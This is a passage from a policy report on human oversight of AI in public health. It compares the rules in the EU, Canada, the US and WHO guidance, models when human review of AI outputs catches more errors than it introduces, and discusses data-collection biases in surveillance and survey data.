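IntuitionLabs describes the guidance as a non-binding draft that companies should not yet implement. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* lists ten principles that the agency developed with the European Medicines Agency and published in January 2026, but still gives the January 2025 version of this guidance. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in July that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. Even a final version of the guidance would apply to drug submissions,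 so a health department can borrow the method but has no duty to use it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring to uses with minimal risk. Most oversight duties apply to high-risk systems.

Article 10 requires the provider, usually the developer, to examine where the training and test data came from, what they are supposed to measure, and what biases they may contain. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

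Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system.

Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a health department that buys the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs.

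Canada requires a person to make the final decision at the upper levels of its scale, whereas the EU articles usually require only a person with the means to step in. The EU's main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. ArriveCAN would have had trouble meeting Article 14, because officers couldn't reverse results that their screens didn't show.

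The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of them were due to start. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

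The same law widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. This could help agencies check whether a model works worse for a minority group, which often requires sensitive data.

Annex III of the Act lists particular high-risk uses. Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that a system is not high-risk merely because it operates in a listed sector, so the Act's frequent mentions of health don't imply that most public health AI is high-risk.

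| Public health use | Probable status under the Act |
|---|---|
| Spotting clusters in emergency department records | Not in Annex III |
| Forecasting hospital admissions | Not in Annex III |
| Ranking neighbourhoods for outreach | Not in Annex III |
| Answering questions about vaccines with a chatbot | Not in Annex III, but people must know they are dealing with AI |
| Deciding who is eligible for a public health service | In Annex III |
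| Prioritising emergency calls or triaging emergency patients | In Annex III |
| Assessing the health risk that a traveller poses | In Annex III |
| Reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis | High-risk as a product, if medical device law requires an outside assessment |

A use listed in Annex III can still be exempt from the high-risk duties if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. Surveillance, forecasting and public messaging, three of the five main uses of public health AI, normally fall outside Annex III. Allocation is covered only when the system assesses individuals.

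The Annex III list is a poor guide to how much harm a system could do in public health. It mostly covers decisions about individuals, but a forecast that underestimates a severe flu season could leave a whole region short of hospital beds. A health department shouldn't take "not high-risk" to mean that nobody needs to check the model.

### Automated decisions under data protection law

Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person (Article 22). *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) lists three exceptions: decisions necessary for a contract, decisions that a law authorises with safeguards, and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. The exceptions are narrower for decisions that use health data and require either explicit consent or a legal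 basis in substantial public interest.

Article 22 applies to decisions that are "solely" automated. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid the article by having an official sign every result. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks used to decide on loans. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither SCHUFA nor the bank would have had to answer for the automated part.

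By the same reasoning, a health ministry could not buy risk scores for individual patients and have a clerk approve whatever the scores implied. A court might still treat a public agency's own score differently, since SCHUFA concerned two private companies. But the ruling, much like the FDA's draft, is based on how much a score influences decisions in practice, which gives agencies a reason to record how often their staff depart from a score.

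Britain has loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits solely automated decisions by default, as long as people are told about the decision and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and a minister can define what counts as meaningful. *Unequal Uncertainty* cites critics who think this encourages token human involvement. The new default excludes special-category data, which include health data, so many public health decisions about individuals will stay under stricter rules.

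Like a right to contest, Article 22 protects individuals, so it would do little to help a neighbourhood ranked too low. Article 22 also doesn't apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement, whereas Canada's directive covers a system even when an officer makes every decision.

### US federal agencies and the WHO

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The rules apply to "high-impact" AI, which the law firm Epstein Becker Green explains as AI whose output is a principal basis for certain consequential decisions. High-impact uses include diagnosis, treatment decisions, eligibility for health insurance and the allocation of care in public programmes, according to *White House mandates AI leadership at federal agencies* in Becker's Hospital Review.

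For these uses, an agency must test the system and assess its impact before deployment, monitor it afterwards, and train the people who operate it. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, human oversight must also be "commensurate with the risks". This leaves each agency to decide whether a person must sign off on every case or a quarterly review is enough.

The memo gave agencies until April 2026 to put these practices in place, but it allowed exceptions. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, an agency's chief AI officer can exempt a pilot of limited scale and duration, and can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or impede critical operations. In an epidemic, an agency could plausibly argue that almost any delay does both. Canada's rules on pilots are stricter.

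The memo covers agencies such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention but not state or county health departments. According to the FDA (2026), federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" under Executive Order 14434, which matters when searching for later documents.

WHO guidance has no legal force, but it covers more of the pipeline than most of these rules. In its 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health, WHO says humans should remain in control of health systems and medical decisions. It also proposes a "human warranty", with points of human supervision before and after the algorithm runs. Patients and clinicians would help evaluate a system during development and once it is in use. WHO leaves countries to decide how much supervision is enough.

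### Frameworks written for public health

Some writers think that general rules for AI do not suit public health. CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems* reports on a 2026 commentary in which the physicians Terry Adirim and Amy Molten argue that agencies are adopting AI haphazardly. They say that industry-driven AI in its current form cannot be used ethically in public health systems, and they want common rules, with separate validation and safeguards for groups such as children, rural residents and people in prison. The commentary does not test a new method, but it addresses a weakness of the official scales. Canada gives a system one impact level even if it works well in Toronto and badly in a remote northern community.

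Among other frameworks from 2026, Zahid and colleagues' applies mainly to training, and Adam and colleagues' boundary between prediction and profiling applies to data collection. Darapaneni and colleagues' framework, which matches human positions to the stakes, is closest to the official scales. An agency could use all three without contradiction, but it would still have to decide what counts as high stakes.

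### Which stages the rules reach

| Rule | Data collection | Training | Evaluation | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Data must be relevant, accurate and up to date | No rule on who chooses the target | Bias tests; outside review from level II | Human final decision at levels III and IV |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Representative data; checks for bias | Provider must examine what the data measure | Test data must meet the same standards | People able to override or stop the system |
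| GDPR Article 22 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Limits on solely automated decisions about individuals |
| FDA draft | Part of the evidence for credibility | Part of the evidence for credibility | Main focus; more evidence for higher risk | Influence on the decision affects the risk rating |
| US memo on high-impact AI | Part of the impact assessment | No rule on who chooses the target | Testing before use | Oversight in proportion to risk |

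The biggest gap in the rules is at the training stage. Article 10 requires providers to examine what their data are supposed to measure, but it doesn't specify who should choose the target. An engineer could choose ambulance call-outs as a proxy for deaths, document the reasons and comply. The rules also don't specify who sets the threshold.

None of these five rules binds a US county health department that builds its own overdose model. The county can write its own rules and could start by naming the official who chooses the model's target and threshold.

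## How often human reviewers catch errors, and when review is worth having

A county that writes its own rules has to decide which of its software's outputs a person should check. Reviewers miss some errors and sometimes change outputs that were right, so checking everything may not be the safest choice. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points out that keeping a human in the loop relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

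### The review calculation

Whether it is worth reviewing a particular output depends on five quantities:

- **p** is the chance that the output is wrong.
- **d** is the chance that the reviewer corrects it if it is wrong.
- **f** is the chance that the reviewer spoils it if it is right.
- **L** is the loss from an error.
- **c** is the cost of the review, including staff time and any harm from the delay.

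On average, a review saves p·d·L by correcting errors and loses (1 − p)·f·L by creating new ones. It pays when

p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·L + c

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of errors and makes 3% of correct outputs wrong. The table shows how this review would affect 1,000 outputs from accurate software and from poor software.

| | Software wrong 2% of the time | Software wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
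| Errors before review | 20 | 200 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 12 | 120 |
| Right outputs the reviewer spoils | 29 | 24 |
| **Errors after review** | **37** | **104** |

The same reviewer raises the accurate software's error rate from 2% to 3.7% and lowers the poor software's from 20% to 10.4%. If review costs nothing, it is worth having when the software's error rate is above p = f/(d + f), or about 4.8%, where d is the share of errors the reviewer corrects and f is the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes. If a review costs a fiftieth as much as an error, this threshold rises to 7.9%.

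When software is accurate, it matters more that reviewers leave correct outputs alone than that they catch more errors. If a reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 3% of correct outputs, review fixes more errors than it introduces only when the software's error rate is above 4.8%. Raising the share of errors caught to 90% would lower that break-even point only to 3.2%, but cutting the share of correct outputs wrongly changed to 1% would lower it to 1.6%.

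The formula gives equal weight to both kinds of error, but one is often more harmful than the other. Suppose an official reviews proposed isolation orders and can only cancel them. Cancelling a wrong order spares a healthy person from confinement, while cancelling a correct one lets an infectious person go free. If 2% of the proposed orders are wrong, this reviewer still does more good than harm as long as a wrongful confinement is at least two and a half times as bad as a wrongful release. Someone has to make that value judgment before anyone can tell whether the review is worth having. The formula also leaves out reasons for human decisions other than accuracy, so an agency might want an official to sign isolation orders even if this adds a few mistakes.

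### Sending doubtful cases to people

The chance of an error differs from case to case, and software can often estimate it. Suppose a program marks 200 of its 1,000 outputs as doubtful, and 20% of those are wrong, compared with 2% of the other 800. The reviewer is the same as before.

| What the reviewer checks | Outputs reviewed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 56 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 51 |
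| Only the doubtful outputs | 200 | 37 |

Checking only the doubtful outputs takes a fifth of the work of checking everything and removes more than three times as many errors, because the reviewer can't introduce errors into the 784 correct outputs that go unchecked.

Software **abstains** when it passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. Software that codes death records, for instance, can set aside the certificates it can't classify with enough confidence. Under **Chow's rule**, the standard rule for when to abstain, software should hand over a case when the chance of an error is greater than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, the software should hand over any case it has more than a 5% chance of getting wrong.

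The review calculation gives the same 5% cutoff for a perfect reviewer, who corrects every error and introduces none. For the reviewer in the example, the cutoff rises to about 12.7%, because handing over a case now risks introducing an error.

Hospitals already have a version of this. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes AI tools that act without prior review but may escalate cases to staff based on preset uncertainty criteria. But escalating cases by uncertainty alone would ignore how much is at stake. Like Canada's directive, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* matches the intensity of review to the risk. In the formula, a larger L justifies more review because the cost of a review is then relatively smaller.

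Sending only low-confidence outputs to reviewers fails if the software assigns high confidence to its errors. If an emergency department starts using a new abbreviation for overdoses, the software might misread every note that contains it and still report high confidence, so no reviewer would see those notes. An agency therefore also needs to check a random sample of the high-confidence outputs.

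Review also fails if the cases that are hard for the software are just as hard for people, as a blurred chest X-ray may be. Suppose the software is wrong on 20% of doubtful cases, and the reviewer corrects 30% of those errors but changes 15% of the correct outputs to wrong ones. Review would then raise the error rate to 26%. The agency would do better to pay for a second X-ray or a laboratory test than for a human opinion on the first X-ray.

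### Physicians working with a failing AI

The 60% and 3% above are assumptions. Some measured values come from a randomised trial, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026), which Neely (2026) summarises in *A human in the loop is not a control*. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI to help them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

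In the last block the AI was wrong every time, so the physicians' accuracy there equals d, the share of the AI's errors they corrected, which was about 58%. The first block gives a rough estimate of f, the share of the AI's right answers that they changed to wrong ones. The AI alone would have been right 90% of the time, and physicians who used it were right about 81% of the time, so f must be at least 10%. If they also corrected 58% of the AI's errors in that block, f was about 16%. At those rates, review would improve accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than 22% of the time.

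On a question with two possible answers, a reviewer who ignored the software and tossed a coin would catch half its errors, so a catch rate of 58% is only 8 percentage points better than chance. That reviewer would also overturn half the software's correct answers. Anyone who reports the share of errors caught (d) should therefore also report the share of correct answers overturned (f). That share may often be high in medicine, since *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians frequently dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their own first impressions.

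Only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned a decline without being asked, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly. An agency that relied on its reviewers to report a broken system would probably have heard from one in eight of them.

The trial took place in a laboratory and tested a single skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. In the last block, the researchers deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard with what they saw. Real software, by contrast, is rarely wrong every time, and most real failures are less abrupt, though that doesn't make them easier to spot.

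### When people and AI do better together

A single trial can't show what usually happens. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. This made it possible to test separately for **human augmentation**, which means that people do better with AI than without it, and **human-AI synergy**, which means that the combination does better than either people or AI alone.

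They found augmentation but, on average, no synergy. The combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) higher than people alone, a medium to large gain, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone. An agency that only compares its staff with and without the software could conclude that the partnership works well, even if the software would have done better alone.

The result depended heavily on who was better to start with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, adding them made its results worse by 0.54. One of the experiments in the analysis used the same design for several tasks, including these two:

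| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was wrong 27% of the time on both the hotel reviews and the birds. People raised the error rate to 31% on the hotel reviews but cut it to 10% on the birds, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

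Before a health department adds a review step, it should find out how well the reviewers do without the model. An outreach worker who knows which motel has had three overdoses this month may well improve the model's list of neighbourhoods, but an analyst who has only the model's data probably won't.

When the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They did somewhat better when creating things such as text or images, but that gain could have been due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. These showed a small gain, but they are far too few to rely on.

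The results varied widely around the average of −0.23. Nearly all of that variation came from real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average doesn't predict what any particular health department would see. Many of the experiments used students or online workers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023.

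*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates automatically as new studies appear, found the same basic pattern with newer, generative AI, which produces text and other content. People and AI working together again did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results, which supports the tentative finding from the three earlier experiments.

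The results in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) look more encouraging. People improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI, and they gained even on questions the AI could not solve alone. But the paper measures the gain against people working alone, so Vaccaro and colleagues would call much of it augmentation. In a second dataset, where people received one-way advice, they gained nothing on the questions the AI got wrong. Reviewers who work through a queue of finished outputs are in much the same position, so it may be worth letting them question the software instead of just showing them its answer.

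The same research found that skill at working alone and skill at working with AI are only moderately related, and that the best solo performers are not always the best when working with AI. A department could choose reviewers by testing how well they review, rather than automatically giving the job to its most senior epidemiologist.

### Overseers of a discriminatory AI

Reviewers are supposed to prevent discrimination as well as errors. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether reviewers can stop an AI from discriminating. Most of the team worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

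The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers in a timed task and decided how much of a borrowed sum to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs and strongly favoured men. A "fair" version left both out and was somewhat less accurate. Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

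The researchers told the professionals using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as readily as others followed the fair AI. Professionals without an AI slightly favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

The professionals didn't defer to the software very much, so automation bias is a poor explanation for this. When the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals were averse to the algorithm and overrode it partly to suit their own preferences.

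A log full of overrides can therefore be misleading. It shows that staff have some influence over the result, which matters to the courts, but the overrides may be correcting errors, introducing bias or doing nothing useful. To find out which, the agency has to compare them with what happened afterwards.

The stakes in this experiment were a few euros, and the task of picking the person quickest at sums isn't much like allocating naloxone. But the overseers knew what was wrong with the AI and could see each applicant's gender and nationality, advantages that many public health staff lack. A supervisor with a list of neighbourhoods may not know which groups the model underserves.

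In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted feedback on how their decisions turned out and advice on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and monitoring the outcomes of the whole system. Discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, so someone who sees one case at a time can't easily detect it.

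### Why reviewers miss errors

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), error detection depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the overseer can find it, and whether the available ways of intervening work. Several common features of review work make errors less detectable and overseers less able to find them.

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first is more likely to agree with it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, treat this anchoring as a separate bias that adds to automation bias, the general tendency to accept what software suggests. Reviewers also tend to accept wrong outputs that match their expectations and reject right ones that don't, so the same person can trust a system too much in some cases and too little in others. For example, an epidemiologist who expects few cases this week may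 approve a report that misses a cluster and dismiss a correct alert.

**Rare errors.** A reviewer who checks 50 outputs a day will encounter about one error a day if the software is wrong 2% of the time, but only about one every two working weeks if it is wrong 0.2% of the time. Staying alert for that long with nothing to find is hard, and Mitchell and colleagues note that people lose the ability to engage with systems that don't need regular intervention. So d probably falls as software gets more accurate, and the table of 1,000 outputs, which keeps d at 60%, likely overstates how well human review works on accurate software.

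The FDA, the EU and WHO all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). But clinicians may make hundreds of decisions a day, as *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* points out, and can't constantly monitor every output. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 conversations between an AI coach and people in therapy, warns that reviewing every message is impractical and can cause errors through fatigue, but that clinicians who check only occasionally will miss important failures.

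The problem is worse with AI agents, which carry out many steps without a person directing each one. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who have to approve one step after another stop paying close attention. An agent that gathers outbreak reports, writes a summary and drafts an alert could easily require 20 approvals in a morning.

A reviewer who has only the software's summary, and no independent evidence, can check whether the summary makes sense but not whether it is true. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgments may be correlated because both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. In the county example, people who are afraid to call an ambulance are missing from the call-out data, so an analyst who checks the forecast against that data will miss them too. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence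 that users of generative AI take fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy.

**Loss of skill.** In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a system becomes more capable, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues collect newer studies that link prolonged use of AI to weaker critical thinking and pattern recognition, although some of this evidence is preliminary. Beginners may be at greater risk than experts because they may never learn the skill. If software investigated every routine food poisoning cluster for five years, new investigators might face a difficult one without ever having handled an easy one.

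### Outputs with no agreed right answer

Calculating d or f requires knowing which outputs were wrong. This is straightforward for a forecast of hospital admissions, since the admissions either happen or don't, but much harder for a chatbot's advice about vaccines. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that the open-ended outputs of general-purpose AI have no settled standard of correctness. A summary can mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence in it is true. They write mainly about policing but expect the same problem in other public services.

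*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises a similar problem about fairness. If people disagree about which outcome would have been fair, it is hard to establish that the software unduly influenced a reviewer. Under the EU AI Act, reviewers are supposed to stay alert to automation bias, but in such cases a regulator would struggle to show that a reviewer had failed to do so.

An agency can measure how often reviewers catch some errors by breaking the AI's output into things they can check. For an outbreak summary, these might be the number of cases, the dates, the places and the source of each claim. Whether the summary gives a fair overall picture will remain a matter of judgment.

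### What happens after launch

Agencies rarely seem to collect these figures once a system is in use. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. The researchers responded with a six-point checklist covering initial design through maintenance.

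Yesil concludes that oversight disappears as soon as the software goes live. The finding doesn't quite support that, because a hospital may have had unreported oversight arrangements. Twelve studies are also a small sample, and all of them concern patient care. Still, public health agencies probably don't do much better, since most have less money for software than hospitals do.

The lack of follow-up matters because the error rate, p, changes. A county might reasonably stop reviewing outputs that are wrong 2% of the time, but a change in the local drug supply could push the error rate to 10%, well past the break-even point. Unless someone keeps checking a sample of outputs, the county will keep skipping review after it has become worthwhile.

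*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), in The Regulatory Review, reports that the legal scholar Nicholson Price wants developers and regulators to test how medical AI performs with minimal oversight by clinicians. Once it is on the market, experts would audit random samples. Price favors this partly because products that need less supervision could reach places with few clinicians. Small and rural health departments have the same shortage. The proposal suits software with a low error rate, but it depends on measuring that rate honestly before removing the reviewers.

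### Designing the review work

Telling reviewers to be careful is not enough. AHRQ PSNet's *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024) summarises a 2024 commentary by Julia Adler-Milstein, Donald Redelmeier and Robert Wachter that calls for design strategies to make human vigilance more effective. Several such strategies are available, but the evidence for them is uneven.

Cognitive forcing, in which reviewers judge a case before seeing the AI's answer, is meant to prevent anchoring. The heart-sound trial tested it with one group of physicians and found that it did not improve their performance. In the final block, they were 52% accurate, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. The conditions in that block were strange, so it would be unwise to reject the method on this result, but there is no good reason to require it for every case, especially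 as it roughly doubles the work.

Human review may be more useful for monitoring the software. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that clinicians who use AI to write up their consultations should write their own brief version of about 1 note in 20 before they read the AI's. Comparing the two can show what the software regularly leaves out. An outreach supervisor could do the same twice a year by listing 20 neighbourhoods before opening the model's list.

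Neely proposes planting known errors in the work and measuring how often reviewers catch them. This gives an agency its own value of d instead of one borrowed from a trial of heart sounds, and it gives reviewers the feedback that the professionals in the European experiment asked for. Reviewers should also see errors more often, which may help them stay alert.

The test needs a large enough sample. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be between about 46% and 74%. The agency should also include outputs it knows to be right, because f affects the result more when software is accurate, and it is harder to measure. If reviewers spoil 3 out of 100 right outputs, the true rate could be below 1% or above 8%. With d at 60%, the break-even point would be less than 2% in the first case and about 12% in the second. Someone also has to remove the planted errors before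 they reach the public, since a fake measles alert would be worse than most real mistakes.

**Caseload limits.** If a proper check takes three minutes, a reviewer with six free hours can do 120 a day. If the software sends 600 a day, each gets 36 seconds. The agency can add staff, send reviewers fewer cases or admit that most outputs will go unchecked. Any of these is better than recording all 600 as properly reviewed. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise their own fatigue. These proposals are sensible, but they come from a position paper, not a trial, and nobody has established how many cases a day is too many for public health work.

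Adding a second reviewer can improve or worsen results, depending on what happens when the two disagree. The table is based on two reviewers who each correct 60% of errors and wrongly change 3% of correct outputs, and who make their mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Errors caught | Right outputs spoiled | Errors left if software is wrong 2% of the time | Errors left if software is wrong 20% of the time |
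|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| One reviewer | 60% | 3% | 3.7% | 10.4% |
| Two reviewers, either can change the output | 84% | 5.9% | 6.1% | 7.9% |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to a change | 36% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 12.9% |

Letting either reviewer make a change works best when the software is poor, but triples the errors when the software is accurate. Requiring both reviewers to agree on a change is the only arrangement in the table that reduces errors when the software is right 98% of the time.

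Real reviewers are less independent than this. If both see the same output and anchor on it, they will tend to miss the same errors, and paying for a second reviewer achieves less. The second reviewer should at least not see the first one's verdict, and ideally should have a different source of information. It also makes sense to save second reviewers for doubtful cases, as some breast screening programmes do when they use software to decide which mammograms two people should read.

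Catching an error achieves little if the reviewer can't act on it. Duke Health's *Comment* describes a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, who say meaningful oversight requires knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge it, and a practical ability to intervene. Officers dealing with ArriveCAN travellers lacked the knowledge and the ability to intervene, because their screens did not show the app's wrong result.

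Formal authority may not be enough either. The bankers and recruiters in the European experiment did not want to go against company guidelines, and a junior analyst may hesitate to switch off a system that the health officer has praised in public. An agency can make that decision easier by setting the conditions for it in advance. It might require the duty epidemiologist to suspend automatic alerts if more than 5% of a weekly sample are wrong, or if reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted errors.

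A trigger based on totals also avoids the weakness found in the heart-sound trial because it doesn't depend on any individual noticing that the system has got worse. Neely reports that the trial's researchers favour controls of this kind, in which the organisation looks for patterns across thousands of decisions. Gaube and colleagues likewise separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which tracks a system's performance over days or weeks and can lead to its redesign. The county would need different people for the two jobs, because the supervisor who checks today's routes doesn't have the data or time to track six months of forecasts.

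Staff also need to be able to work without the system. The bladder cancer review recommends that physicians keep up their basic skills through simulation exercises and scheduled "AI-free" practice. A health department could switch off its outbreak software for one day every quarter and have staff find clusters by hand. If they can't do this on an ordinary day, nobody will be willing to switch the software off during an epidemic.

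## Choosing and collecting data

Planted errors and second reviewers help people catch recognisable mistakes in a model's output, but they do little about mistakes in the records the model learned from. If residents of a neighbourhood avoid calling ambulances, the model will give it a low score that matches the call-out records, so the supervisor has no reason to change it. The data therefore need separate checks before training begins.

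### Five choices to make first

**Which sources to use.** Death certificates are more direct evidence of fatal overdoses than ambulance call-outs, but they arrive late. *Timeliness of Death Certificate Data by Jurisdiction and Selected Causes of Death* (Cisewski, Ahmad and Rossen, 2025) found that, 13 weeks after the deaths occurred, the national database held about 99% of all US death records for 2023 but only 57% of those for drug overdoses, which often need toxicology tests. Overdose records took 33 weeks to reach 95%. If the county's software treated recent months as complete, overdose deaths would seem to be falling everywhere, and most steeply in places where the coroner took longest. An analyst who knows about the delay can adjust for it or leave out the latest months.

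Nearly every death produces a certificate, but some certificates lack important details. According to the National Center for Health Statistics' *Strengthening the Data Infrastructure for Outcomes Research on Mortality* (2023), about 15% of overdose death certificates in 2016 did not name the drug. A map of fentanyl deaths based on these certificates would have missed some of these people, with the biggest gaps where officials most often left out the drug.

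**What counts as a case.** The same centre (NCHS) looked into using birth certificates to count babies with neonatal abstinence syndrome, the withdrawal symptoms that can follow exposure to opioids before birth. Three states had added the condition to their certificates, but each defined it differently, and reporting was uneven. Software could have added their figures together without reporting an error. NCHS decided not to recommend the certificate item and worked with state epidemiologists on a standard definition.

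Definitions also change over time. NCHS classifies causes of death with the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10) and plans to move to the eleventh. Anderson (2023), in *Implementation of ICD-11 for mortality*, expected the move no earlier than January 2028. The plan includes coding one year's deaths under both versions, so that analysts can tell whether a change in deaths from a given cause is real or results from the new classification.

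A single exclusion rule used in data cleaning can remove a whole group of people. If the county's software discarded every record without a home address, it would drop people who were homeless. The rule might affect only 3% of records and still remove many of the people outreach workers most need to find.

**What the agency may lawfully and fairly collect.** A legal limit can leave a bias that nobody can correct. Political allegiance in the United States is linked both to vaccination and to willingness to answer surveys, but the Census Bureau may not ask about it. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki et al., 2021) points out that this may have contributed to errors in the bureau's vaccination figures. Such a bias can be worth accepting to keep people's trust in the census, but anyone who uses the figures should know about it.

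Data can also be lawful to collect but unfair to use, as arrest records might be in the county. This is also the stage to set limits on profiling individuals. Agencies can collect data and still limit how they share it. NCHS, for instance, planned to release the names of drugs on death certificates only as a restricted file.

### Large surveys that were wrong about vaccination

Collecting more data does not necessarily make up for gaps in who is included. Bradley and colleagues tested this by comparing three online surveys, which asked US adults in 2021 whether they had had a COVID-19 vaccine, with the number of first doses that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had counted.

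| Survey | Responses | How it reached people | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Facebook news feed | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Text message and email | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Post, with tablets for people who had no internet | 4.2 points |

The two biggest surveys were the least accurate, and both overestimated uptake. They also appeared the most precise. A random sample of 250,000 people has a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, so a reader would have had good reason to trust the Facebook figure.

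An equation from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, one of the paper's authors, shows how so much data could be so wrong:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population and n is the number of people who answered. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much people differ on the outcome. For a yes-or-no question it is at most 0.5, which it reaches when the population is evenly split. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between responding to the survey and having the outcome, which in this case is being vaccinated.

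The equation is exact. Its derivation starts by assigning each adult a 1 if the survey recorded their answer and a 0 if it did not. The covariance between that number and vaccination equals the survey's error multiplied by n/N, the share of adults who answered. Dividing the covariance by n/N therefore gives the error, and writing the covariance as the correlation between the two variables times their standard deviations gives Meng's version.

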